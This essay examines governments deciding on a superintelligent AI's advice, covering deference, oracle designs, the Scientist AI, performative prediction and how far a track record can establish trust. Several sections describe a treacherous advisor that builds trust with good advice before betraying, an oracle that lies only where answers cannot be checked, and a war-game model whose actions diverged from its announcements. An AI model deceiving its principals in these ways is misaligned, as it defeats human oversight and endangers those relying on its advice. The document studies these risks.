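# Humans deciding on the advice of a superintelligence: stability, ethics and historical comparison

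## What would it mean for a superintelligence to advise and humans to decide?

In an advisory arrangement between people and an AI, the AI regularly recommends what to do and humans hold the formal right to decide. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including judging risks and strategy. Governments already take advice from epidemiologists, generals and central bankers who know more than ministers do in their fields. A superintelligence's advantage would be larger and would cover nearly every field, so a government that doubted its advice could find no better-informed person to ask. People who have thought about this disagree about whether humans would continue to make the decisions in practice, and about how bad it would be if they stopped.

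In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines cleverer than itself, as Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* recounts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "superintelligence" much of its present meaning. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) describes an intellect well beyond the best human minds in almost every field, including "general wisdom and social skills". An advisor's wisdom would make its advice worth having, but its social skill could make the advice hard to resist whether or not it was good. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, which do some things no individual can do but are worse than a single person at many others, such as holding a conversation. So a government that consults its national academy of sciences does not already have a superintelligent advisor. A looser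 usage has appeared since September 2026, when Donald Trump proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. Business Today noted that his administration had yet to define the term.

In late November 2026, superintelligence was still hypothetical. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* described current AI systems as uneven, able to solve advanced mathematics problems but prone to basic errors in multi-step projects. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, nevertheless thinks superintelligence is coming. Raj (2026) reported in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang pointed to the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem that a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved with the help of the company's model Claude. Other mathematicians were still examining the claim. People can check a proof line by line, so even a correct one would show little about how well an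 AI judges an epidemic or a war.

### A decision with no second try

Suppose an epidemic is spreading and a laboratory has a vaccine that nobody has tested in people. A proper trial would take four months, and the wave will have passed by then. The cabinet must release the vaccine now or do without it.

Suppose, to illustrate the difficulty, that 100,000 people will die without the vaccine. If the cabinet releases it, there is a 90% chance that it works and 20,000 die, and a 10% chance that it does harm and 300,000 die. Expected deaths after release are 0.9 × 20,000 + 0.1 × 300,000 = 48,000, less than half the toll of doing nothing. But the cabinet would also be accepting a 10% chance of tripling the death toll by its own act.

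In this report, a "risky" choice is one like this, where the outcome is uncertain, the stakes are high, and there is often no chance to try again. Better forecasts help with such a choice but do not settle it. Two cabinets could accept every number above and still decide differently because they differ in risk attitude, the weight a decider gives to bad outcomes beyond their probability and size. An advisor that recommends release has therefore either adopted someone's risk attitude or supplied its own.

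The lack of a second try also makes it hard to judge the advisor's accuracy. An advisor that put the chance of harm at one in ten may have been right even if the vaccine turns out to be harmful. If the evidence actually pointed to four in ten, the advisor's error will probably go unnoticed as long as the vaccine works. Weather forecasters make thousands of predictions, so anyone can compare their stated probabilities with the weather that followed, but a cabinet may face only one or two epidemics of this kind in a generation.

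### From information to handoff

In the example, the law gives the cabinet formal authority, which is the recognised right to make the decision. Effective authority is actual control over which way the decision goes, whoever holds that right. Economists call it "real authority" and have a theory of how one person can have it while another has formal authority. A minister who signs whatever the chief medical officer submits has formal authority but has mostly lost effective authority.

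How much control shifts to the AI depends on how people use its advice. Uses range from asking for facts to a handoff, in which people give the AI the right to make the decision.

| Practice | What the AI supplies | What the cabinet does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Estimates of how the disease spreads and how the vaccine might fail | Frames the options and chooses |
| Recommendation to weigh | "Release it", with reasons | Examines the reasons and follows them only if they convince |
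| Recommendation with a presumption in its favour | "Release it", with reasons | Releases the vaccine unless it finds a strong reason against |
| Recommendation always followed | "Release it" | Signs the order |
| Handoff | The decision | Nothing, unless it has kept a veto, the power to block |

Deference means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without having been convinced by the reasons. A cabinet that studies the argument for release, finds it sound and acts on it has not deferred, even though it does what the AI recommended. Deference begins with the presumption in favour of the advice and is complete when the cabinet always follows it. The cabinet keeps the formal right to decide in every row of the table before the handoff, which requires a law or a decree. The other shifts require only a change of habit, which nobody has to announce.

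The rows of the table are less distinct in practice than they look. Information can influence a decision as strongly as a recommendation can. If the AI reports that release would cut expected deaths by half, the cabinet will probably release; if it reports a one in ten chance of 300,000 deaths, the cabinet may well hold back. Both reports are true, so whoever chooses which one the cabinet receives has much of the effective authority. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell which practice a government follows. If ministers accept forty recommendations out of forty, they may have examined each one and found it convincing, or they may have stopped reading them. The difference would show only if the AI argued badly for something, which a superintelligence would seldom do, even for a bad proposal.

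Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, quantifies this with a model in which a person acts as the advice directs with probability ε and otherwise does whatever they would have done anyway. The next state of the world is drawn from the mixture (1 − ε)·T₀ + ε·D, where T₀ describes the person's own way of acting and D describes what follows from obeying the advice. The probability ε is close to what reliance means here, the share of decisions in which people do what the advisor says without judging for themselves. At ε = 0 the advice has no effect, and at ε = 1 the AI is, in Oberman's phrase, "a direct agent acting through the human".

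Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds them usually right, stops checking, and a year later could not reconstruct the route alone. The driver was free to ignore any instruction, but Oberman argues that this freedom is a property of one exchange, whereas safety has to hold over a whole relationship. He acknowledges that his model leaves out cases where a person uses advice to form a different plan, for instance by inferring from a suggested turn that there must be traffic ahead. A cabinet that weighs recommendations does this all the time. Since ε measures deference but not persuasion, a low value would not prove that the advisor had little influence.

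If people always follow an AI's recommendations (ε = 1), the AI has as much control over events as if it had been given the decision outright. But the cabinet could still refuse the next recommendation, and voters know whom to blame. One of the main disputes is whether this is a real safeguard or a formality.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The proposal to have a very capable AI only answer questions began as a safety measure. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined it in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which describes an "Oracle AI" that acts in the world only by answering questions. They worried that a superintelligence with flawed goals would have great power to direct the future, and a general solution had proved harder to find than expected. Confining the system to answers, a method known as boxing, seemed a more modest task, but they concluded that even this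 presents considerable challenges.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with two designs that act as well as answer questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range aims in the world. In the epidemic, an oracle would tell the cabinet whether to release the vaccine. A genie told to distribute it would organise the distribution and then stop, and a sovereign in charge of public health would release it on its own initiative. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, sorts the designs partly by oversight, meaning how much ongoing say humans have in what the AI does.

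Bostrom thought the differences were less fundamental than they seem. An oracle can give step-by-step instructions that achieve what a genie would have achieved, or write the source code for a genie. In his view the designs differ mainly in the precautions they allow, and the oracle allows the best ones, because people can confine it and its goal can be comparatively simple. He suggested limiting it to a stored body of information and a fixed number of computational steps. Its goal could be to answer one question and then shut down, so it would have no reason to manoeuvre people into asking easier questions later. Or people could build several oracles with different code and information, prevent them from communicating, and look at an answer only when all of them agree. Because a question has many possible false answers but only one true one, agreement would be some evidence of honesty.

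Bostrom added that even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful where an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with a mathematical proof. Where checking takes a lot of work, people could check a random sample. But he conceded that a deceptive oracle might answer truthfully only those questions it believed people could verify. People could not verify the answer to the cabinet's question. Comparing several oracles would help the cabinet somewhat more, at least with the forecasts, though oracles built by similar methods might make the same mistake. The question of how much weight to give the one in ten chance of catastrophe may have no single right answer for them to agree on.

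Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, raised a more basic objection to the oracle idea in a reply reproduced in *Superintelligence 15*. He argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, including which information to gather, which lines of reasoning to pursue and how to improve itself. If so, an oracle is an agent whose only output is answers, and its safety depends on its goals. Others dispute this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a question-answering "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

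Bostrom also did not conclude that the oracle was the safest choice overall. An oracle that works perfectly gives immense power to whoever asks the questions, and that person may be corrupt or foolish. A sovereign, though dangerous, could in principle favour no person or group. The oracle literature thus contains two separate fears, one about the machine and one about its owner, and a measure against the first may do nothing about the second.

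### Is the advisor on our side?

An AI is aligned if it pursues what its principals, the people it works for, intend, even when nobody can check. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways an AI can fall short of this, neither of which requires malice. Developers may specify the goal badly, so that the AI does what they specified but not what they meant. For example, an advisor trained to keep recorded epidemic deaths low might favour a vaccine that later kills people in some other way, because those deaths would not be recorded as epidemic deaths. Or the AI may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended, one that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing but the wrong behaviour afterwards.

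What the cabinet ought to do depends on which of three situations it is in.

In the first case, the advisor is aligned and people know it. The cabinet need not wonder whose side the AI is on, but it may still wonder whether a forecast is mistaken, since alignment is about aims and does not make the AI infallible. It also has to ask whose risk attitude the recommendation reflects. Legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others, remains an issue too, because it is different from skill at making them. Any objection to deference that still applies in this case is not about trust, so better safety engineering will not answer it.

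The advisor may instead be aligned without anyone being able to confirm it. The recommendation to release the vaccine is just as good as before, but the cabinet cannot tell. There is some reason to expect this situation. OpenAI reports in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late 2026, that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It also argues that something far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if perfectly aligned, and it proposes limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people. On the invented figures, a cabinet that refuses good advice because it cannot verify the source fails to save an expected 52,000 lives.

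Finally, the advisor may be misaligned. An AI with aims of its own could give good advice for years so that people will trust it and follow its advice when its aims conflict with theirs. Until then, its record could look the same as that of an aligned advisor whose alignment nobody has been able to confirm. With deaths rising and the vaccine decision pending, the cabinet has to choose one policy for both cases.

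## What could people gain from such an advisor?

Refusing good advice leads to worse outcomes, and people who favour an advisory arrangement think governments do this all the time. Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of superhuman AI, argued this in detail in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He assumes that the AI forecasts far better than people do and that its users can check its honesty, so his argument concerns an advisor known to be aligned.

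Shulman expects some of the largest changes outside the hard sciences, on questions where people now reach whatever answer suits them, such as what a policy will do or what a foreign leader intends. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that a claim is true. People who find the claim convenient act as if the chance were 100%, and their opponents act as if it were 0%. An estimate that both sides trusted would greatly improve the decision, even though it would still be uncertain.

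### COVID-19 with a trusted advisor

His main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he retells from beginning to end with trusted AIs advising the people in charge.

Years before the COVID outbreak, experts knew that pandemics recur, and SARS and MERS had shown that coronaviruses were dangerous. Shulman puts the damage from COVID at more than $10 trillion and thinks that up to $100 billion a year would have been worth spending on prevention. Even if a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage comes only once a century, it costs an average of $100 billion a year, so spending that much on prevention is reasonable if it works. The money would have paid for, among other things, surveillance networks able to identify a new pathogen when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

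The advisor adds least at this step, because experts already knew about the danger and governments had not acted on it. Shulman's general answer is that voters could ask their own AIs which party would leave them better off in four years, which would give politicians a reason to care. But a once-in-a-century pandemic has only about a 4% chance of occurring within four years, so it might not change many votes.

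Shulman's case is stronger once the outbreak begins. Local officials in Wuhan may have held back bad news because it could hurt their careers. In his version, the national leadership has an AI that reads local reports and newspapers, works out what is happening and forecasts what an uncontrolled epidemic would do to the economy and the ruling party. The local officials also have an AI advisor, which tells them what to do given the country's objectives. The leadership listens because its position is at risk, and the officials listen because they can point to the advice if their superiors are angry, which makes reporting the outbreak safer for them than hiding it.

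The next failure was in testing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, developed a faulty test and meanwhile stopped others from testing. A president cannot easily tell whether such an agency's objections to outside testing are sound. An AI he trusted could tell him they were not, and forecast how an untracked epidemic would damage his chances of re-election.

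The American government then paid, through Operation Warp Speed, for mass production of vaccines before their trials had finished. Shulman thinks spending at least ten times as much would have been worthwhile. European governments haggled over the price, received less vaccine early on and, by his estimate, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. The advisor would show politicians how much harm a delay would do, and they could cite its advice if they bought a vaccine that turned out not to work.

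Shulman thinks that challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly, could have let vaccine distribution start months earlier. Donald Trump already wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election, but he didn't know in detail where the process would stall and had too few competent people he trusted to push it along. The AI would have warned him about quibbles over which version of the virus to give volunteers, and about regulators who went home for the weekend when they could have decided three days earlier. It would also have told him which rule to cancel or which official to replace.

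At most of these steps the politician listens out of self-interest. That is enough in Shulman's story because he thinks a fast vaccine was good for both Trump's campaign and the public. But if concealing an outbreak until after the vote were the best way to win an election, an advisor devoted to re-election would recommend it. Shulman's argument therefore also requires voters to have good advice, so that they would punish a politician who did this.

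The account is a thought experiment, so it has no data on what a superintelligence would have told British ministers in 2020. Historians can study only the advice that scientists gave them. Shulman also writes with hindsight. Spending ten times as much on vaccines looks obviously right now because they worked, but an advisor in the spring of 2020 would have had to estimate the chance of success.

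### Who gets the blame

The most original part of Shulman's case is about blame. In the earlier example of the cabinet with an untested vaccine, voters will hold ministers responsible if they release it and it kills 300,000 people, but many will blame the disease if ministers hold it back and 100,000 people die. A minister who wants to keep the job therefore has a reason to hold it back, even though releasing it would halve the expected number of deaths.

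If everyone knows that a trusted AI recommended release, ministers who follow the advice and are unlucky can cite it in their defence. Those who refuse it and preside over 100,000 deaths will, in Shulman's words, "look much worse to the voters". If the AI's reputation were strong enough, ignoring its advice would come to look like malpractice. Malpractice law tends to protect a doctor who followed accepted practice, even if the patient died, and to expose one who departed from it without good reason.

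This would remove a bias towards doing nothing, but people would feel the same pressure to follow the advice when it was wrong. Suppose a minister has good grounds to think that the vaccine's chance of doing harm is four in ten, rather than the one in ten the AI reports. Expected deaths after release are then 0.6 × 20,000 + 0.4 × 300,000 = 132,000, which is worse than doing nothing. The minister would still be personally safer recommending release. So fear of blame improves decisions only if the advisor deserves its reputation, and it discourages the people best placed to notice when the advisor doesn't.

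Shulman calls people's ability to trust that the AI is honest a potentially "absolutely critical linchpin", and he wants them to be able to verify its honesty themselves or through someone they trust.

### An AI that only explains and predicts

The most developed proposal for building an honest advisor comes from LawZero, a nonprofit where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads research. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that companies now train AI models to be assistants, which means training them to please. This leads to flattery and, more generally, to goals that nobody intended. If such a model advised a government, it might tell ministers what they hoped to hear.

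The "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the available data. An inference machine answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simpler and fit the data better. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the laboratory data on the vaccine equally well, but one predicts no chance of harm and the other predicts a 20% chance. The Scientist AI would report a 10% chance. Ordinary training can produce a neural network that relies on only one of the theories, and it would report either 0% or 20%.

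The design also separates what people say from what is true. When a document in the training data claims that a vaccine is safe, the system records only that someone wrote this and has to infer whether the vaccine is safe. This should make the system less likely to repeat a popular mistake.

Bengio and colleagues think this advisor would be safer than an agent because an agent must have intelligence, the means to act and goals of its own to be dangerous. The Scientist AI would be intelligent, but its only actions would be to state probabilities, and it would not prefer one outcome to another. An agent that wanted the cabinet to release the vaccine would have a reason to understate the one in ten chance of harm, but a system with no preference would not. They also expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the single correct probability for each question, whereas more power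 makes an agent with a badly specified goal better at exploiting the mistake.

A later paper turns part of this into mathematics. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that training never reward a predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. They then consider harms so difficult to bring about that a predictor would have to understate the danger consistently, across many questions. Few possible predictors would do that by chance, and the training gives no signal that would help to find one. The result is a bound:

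probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those equally far from the correct answers, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If, for illustration, R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper proves that the bound follows from its assumptions, but its argument that R and C are small is informal. It also excludes honest mistakes and misuse, and leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise a given danger.

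In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system would not lie but concedes that it may withhold knowledge. Withholding knowledge could still sway a cabinet.

A Scientist AI would suit a cabinet that wanted information and meant to decide for itself how much risk to take. Shulman's advisor also tells a president how to get a vaccine out quickly, down to which officials to replace. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that people can turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what would achieve a goal, doing what it suggests, reporting the results and asking again. A president who managed a vaccine programme this way would be turning it into an agent, so many of the gains in Shulman's story come from a use that the 2026 safety argument does not cover. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, Bengio now believes that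 the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be that reliable in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Even an AI with no goals affects the world if people believe its forecasts. Suppose people will take a new vaccine mainly if they expect others to take it. If the AI announces that 80% will do so, 80% do, and if it announces 30%, 30% do. Both forecasts would be accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one to publish. Researchers call this performative prediction. Bengio and colleagues concede that a purely predictive AI could in effect be free to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts, and that an AI aiming for long-run accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

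Bengio and colleagues' first remedy is to ask what would happen if the forecast had no influence, for example because someone deleted it before anyone read it. This removes the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts, but it doesn't tell ministers how many people will take the vaccine after the announcement, which is what they want to know. Bengio and colleagues would also have a second copy of the AI assess whether revealing the forecast might do harm.

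The 2026 paper goes further by having the predictor estimate what each possible announcement would lead to. Separate software would then choose among the forecasts that would come true if announced, using criteria that people can inspect. Sometimes no forecast would come true once announced. For example, if the AI says that hospitals will overflow, people stay at home and the hospitals cope, but if it says that they will cope, people go out and the hospitals overflow. In that case the software could pick the forecast that comes closest to coming true.

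In the vaccine example, a rule that preferred fewer deaths would select the 80% forecast. Most people would probably approve, but the forecast would then also be a public health measure, and whoever wrote the rule would have made a policy choice. Bengio and colleagues have a good answer to the fear that a predictor will secretly steer the world, but under their approach the people who set the criteria steer it instead.

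Performative prediction also makes it harder for an advisor to earn trust. If an AI warns of an epidemic and the government prevents it, some people will remember the warning as a false alarm.

### Why sceptics doubt the gains

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised the objection that some social questions may have no answer that intelligence alone can find, at least without experiments that nobody could run. Shulman replied that some people already forecast better than others, so there is skill to improve on, and that people understand disease and the economy far better than they did 200 years ago. He said AI would add vastly more of the effort that produced those gains. He also argued that in 2020 the people who best understood the new mRNA vaccines were the ones who saw that past vaccine trials were a poor guide to how long these would take.

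He accepts that a lack of data would limit an AI in some fields. A program can learn from millions of games of Go, but there is only one world economy to learn from. He thinks a brilliant AI would forecast the economy much better than today's forecasters, but much worse than it could if it had billions of planets to study. His reply refutes the claim that intelligence would add nothing, but how much it would add for a new pathogen remains unknown. The gains look most certain in cases like the CDC's test, where someone already had the answer and the decision-maker did not know whom to believe.

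Wiblin also doubted that a good record would be enough to make people trust an AI, since they believe many things against the evidence. Shulman answered that the advisor need not convince everyone. Leaders could use AIs that their own allies had built or audited, and act on the advice because they want results. Even if only 5% of voters took such advice seriously, they could have an enormous effect as swing voters. He added that science won wide acceptance, even though some powerful people disliked its findings, because its practical results were plain to see.

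This answer works well for private advice, because a president can fix a testing programme with the help of an AI that the public has never heard of. But the blame mechanism works only if the public trusts the advisor, and a president cannot defend a failed vaccine by citing an AI that half the country thinks his friends rigged. Shulman himself says that most voters could not understand a model's code even if they had it, and that people may prefer AIs that confirm what they already believe. He hopes that weaker but trusted AIs can cross-examine stronger ones under rules that make lies hard to sustain. When he spoke, early experiments with such rules had made some progress but were far from reliable.

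The most damaging objection is that politics is partly a contest. Trump's opponents were much less enthusiastic about a rapid vaccine before the election than after it, and they could have asked their own AI how to slow it down. Shulman replied that most people would find such sabotage horrible, and that it helps the saboteurs only when voters blame the wrong party. He argued that voters with good advisors could tell a government that had caused a disaster from one that had merely been in office at the time. That may be right, but it again depends on public trust, which his answer to the previous objection did not.

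A game in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) makes the objection more precise. Two players each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if they choose the same place. Without advice, each gets half on average. If an AI privately tells one player where the treasure is, that player's average share rises to three quarters. If it tells both, each gets half again. An election resembles this game because one party's gain is the other's loss, but both parties' voters can survive an epidemic. Public advice on an epidemic could therefore save many lives without giving either party an advantage, though a party that cared only about winning would have no reason to want it.

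Mattsson and colleagues also show that a competent, well-meaning advisor can hurt the side it is trying to help. In one of their games, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who does not know which makes a minor attack that leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. Adding an AI that knows the defender's strength and can prove it publicly lowers the defender's average payoff to −3.5. When the defender is strong, the AI says so, the attacker stays away and the payoff is 3. When the defender is weak, the AI keeps quiet, but the attacker infers the weakness from the silence and launches a major attack, for a payoff of −10.

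The defender could avoid this if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. A government with foreign rivals might want such a commitment on some subjects, such as how badly an epidemic had weakened its army. On those subjects, its ministers would lack the protection from blame that published advice gives.

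## When is it rational to follow risky advice that one cannot check?

The gains that Shulman describes come only to people who follow the advice, and in an emergency they must usually follow or refuse it before anyone can tell whether it was right. Philosophers have tried to say exactly what it means to treat someone as an expert in such a case. On the simplest account, your probability for a claim, given that the expert's probability is x, should be x. If you regard a forecaster as an expert and learn that she gives rain a 70% chance, you should give it 70% too, whatever you thought before. With π for your probabilities and P for the expert's, the rule is

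π(q | P(q) = x) = x

where q is any claim and the vertical bar means "given that". This rule goes by the name of Reflection.

### Letting the expert choose for you

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why Reflection fails when experts doubt themselves. Suppose two AIs have studied the vaccine, and your expert is whichever of them reasons better. The first AI gives itself a 70% chance of being the better reasoner. If you suppose that it is, you must treat that as certain. But Reflection also requires you to adopt all of its opinions, including the 70%, and you cannot be both certain and 70% confident. A superintelligence that allowed for flaws in its own reasoning would raise the same problem, so nobody who accepted Reflection could defer to it.

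A common repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert. Dorst and colleagues object that this allows deference to experts who are reliably wrong. For example, you might consider two possible answers to a question equally likely, while an expert always assigns a 20% probability to the true answer and 80% to the false one. Under the repair, you could count as deferring to this expert even though you know it will favour the wrong answer. If it placed an even £1 bet for you, you would certainly lose the pound, whereas you would break even on average by betting on your own judgement.

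Their own account ties opinions to decisions. You defer to an expert if, whatever decision you face, you would rather use its probabilities than your own, which they compare to giving someone power of attorney. They call this condition Value. A decision problem is a finite set of options, and a recommended strategy S always picks an option with the highest expected utility by the expert's probabilities, whatever those turn out to be. You value the expert if, for every decision problem and every recommended strategy,

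Eπ(S) ≥ Eπ(O) for every option O

where Eπ is the average result by your own probabilities. Suppose the expert will give the first answer 90% if it is true and the second answer 80% if that one is true. This expert has some doubts about itself, but you would gladly let it bet for you, because you know that it will favour the right answer.

Nobody can run through every possible decision to see whether Value holds. Dorst and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

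Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

where E(X) is the expert's estimate of X. If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own should be at least t as well. In the epidemic, X could be the number of lives that releasing the vaccine would save. A cabinet that learns that the advisor expects to save at least 50,000 should then expect to save at least 50,000 itself, and the same must hold for every other quantity and threshold. They also prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when you expect its estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

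An expert can therefore deserve complete trust without being certain that it is the expert, but only if its opinions are a weighted average of what it would think if it were certain and what the other candidates for expert think. Its doubts may move it towards the views of other credible advisors, but not towards views that none of them would support.

People usually trust an expert only on certain subjects, and this kind of trust does not require copying the expert's exact opinions. In an example from *Local Trust*, a post based on the paper, you think rain is 40% likely before hearing from a forecaster called Alice. If you learn that she is at least 75% confident of rain, you move to 75%. If you learn that she is exactly 75% confident, you move only to 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. If you had to choose in advance who should handle a bet on the weather,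 you would choose Alice over your present self at any stakes, but you would do better still by hearing her forecast and then adjusting it.

Two assumptions in this theory matter greatly for a superintelligent advisor. First, P represents the probabilities the expert actually has, but a dishonest advisor could have excellent probabilities and report different ones. Second, the definition of Value assumes that the expert chooses for you using its own probabilities but your utilities. So a cabinet could have every reason to trust the AI's private forecasts and still be unwise to follow its recommendations.

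### Should advice replace one's own reasons?

Alice's case bears on an older dispute, which began with commands, about what to do with one's own reasons after an authority has spoken. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz revisits his well-known attempt to explain what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. On his account, authorities serve the people under them. Roughly, you should obey an authority if you will better follow the reasons that apply to you by obeying than by using your own judgement. The authority's directive then replaces at least some of those reasons. Someone who obeys only after weighing the directive against all their other reasons would lose the benefit of having an authority.

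Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her view, an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons on the matter, and I would have the same reason to believe the opposite if the authority believed that. My justification is my own conscientious judgement that believing what the authority believes is more likely to give me a belief that survives my later reflection.

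Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees that an authority's view replaces one's own reasons but thinks that Raz's justification does not carry over from politics to belief. One difference is that a minister can obey an instruction to release a vaccine while privately believing it is a mistake, but nobody can adopt a belief while believing the opposite.

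The main argument for replacing one's own reasons with an authority's advice rests on the authority's track record. Suppose an advisor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and a minister 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A minister who always adopts the advisor's answer is right 95% of the time, while one who keeps their own answer in half of the disagreements is right only 82.5% of the time.

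However, a minister can take both answers into account without choosing a compromise between them. On these figures the advisor is right in 89% of disagreements, so a minister who weighs the two answers properly will always side with the advisor and lose no accuracy. The minister also learns to be about 98% confident when the two agree and 89% confident when they don't. If an error would be catastrophic, that difference may change the decision.

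Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defends adding the AI's view to one's own reasons rather than replacing those reasons with it. He thinks the standard objections to replacement apply with more force to AI than to human experts. A strong record may persuade users that the AI has already considered whatever they know, even when it hasn't. Human experts sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves, which warns others to be careful, but an AI may give no such sign. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis is also left with no reasons of her own about the case.

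Lange's final rule is closer to replacement than this suggests. Users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference when the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI, when the AI shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or when the user has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider. This is sensible for medical scans, but a new vaccine against a new disease may well fall under the first exception. The rule would then suspend deference in the kind of emergency in which a government most needs help. The cabinet would still have to choose, and holding back the vaccine would cost 100,000 lives.

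Other papers reject both policies as general rules. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) criticises replacement as a "Hobbesian approach", after Thomas Hobbes, who wanted subjects to hand their judgement over to a sovereign.

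With a superintelligence, much of this dispute would probably disappear. The minister's answer was useful in the example only because the minister's errors were independent of the advisor's. If the AI has already given the right weight to everything the minister knows, the minister's disagreement adds nothing, and replacing the minister's judgment with the AI's leads to the same belief as adding the AI's judgment to it. The minister might still have evidence about the AI itself, such as a sign that its developers had tampered with it. A compromised AI can't be relied on to report tampering, so this is the evidence a cabinet has most reason to keep weighing for itself.

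### What three hundred good recommendations prove

A cabinet would naturally judge its AI advisor by how well the AI's past advice has worked. Suppose the AI has made 300 important recommendations and none has ended in disaster. If each carries the same independent chance f of disaster, the probability of such a record is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% for f = 1%. So at the usual 95% level of confidence, this record rules out only disaster rates above roughly 1%.

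As a rule of thumb, n successes in a row give an upper limit of about 3/n on the disaster rate. To show that disasters happen less than once in 10,000 recommendations, the cabinet would need about 30,000 successes. At one important recommendation a week, it would collect 300 in just under six years and 30,000 in 577 years.

Even this calculation is too favourable to the advisor, because it assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. An epidemic of a new disease may not, and an advisor that intends to betray people will wait for a good opportunity. Suppose the cabinet begins with a 90% probability that the AI is sound, 5% that it is careless and causes a disaster in 1% of cases, and 5% that it is treacherous and will give perfect advice until it can gain from betrayal. After 300 successes, the probability of carelessness falls to about 0.3%. The probability of treachery rises slightly,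 to 5.2%, because a treacherous AI was as certain as a sound one to produce this record. Only evidence that would differ between a sound AI and a treacherous one could lower that probability, such as an inspection of the AI's internal workings or a test that the AI mistakes for a real opportunity to betray people.

There is some evidence that AI models can be reliable in small matters and deceptive in large ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. Each turn, a model announced what it meant to do, then privately chose an action that could differ from the announcement. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. It acted more aggressively than it had announced 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% at high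 levels. Its opponents had a record of these moves but failed to adapt.

The result shows that a model can produce this pattern without being told to, and that other capable models can miss it. It does not show that Claude would lie to a government it was advising, because bluffing an enemy is a legitimate move in a war game.

### How small must the chance of treachery be?

A cabinet can never reduce the chance of treachery to zero, so it needs to know how much it can tolerate. Let g be what it gains by following honest advice and L what it loses by following treacherous advice, both compared with deciding alone. If the chance of treachery is q, following the advice has an expected value of

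(1 − q)g − qL

which is positive only if q is below g/(g + L). With g = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 1%. If L is 999, it is 0.1%.

The condition is easy to meet for the vaccine. Honest advice to release it saves an expected 52,000 lives. Suppose a treacherous advisor would recommend release only if it knew that the vaccine would raise deaths from 100,000 to 300,000. Then L is 200,000 and the threshold is 52,000/252,000, or about 21%. A cabinet that put the chance of treachery at 5% should release the vaccine. But if treachery could kill all eight billion people on earth, the threshold would fall to about one in 150,000, and nobody could establish from the advisor's past advice that q was that low.

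Here q is the chance that this particular recommendation is treacherous, which may be far lower than the chance that the advisor is misaligned. An AI waiting for an opportunity to betray people would give good advice on most things and save its betrayal for a decision where it would achieve the most. So q is likely to be highest where the potential loss L is highest and the threshold is lowest. A government could therefore reasonably follow an AI's advice on vaccines but refuse its advice to put the army under AI control, even without a specific reason to think the second recommendation was dishonest. Anything that limits the damage, such as releasing the vaccine in one region first or keeping a veto that people can use in time, raises the threshold.

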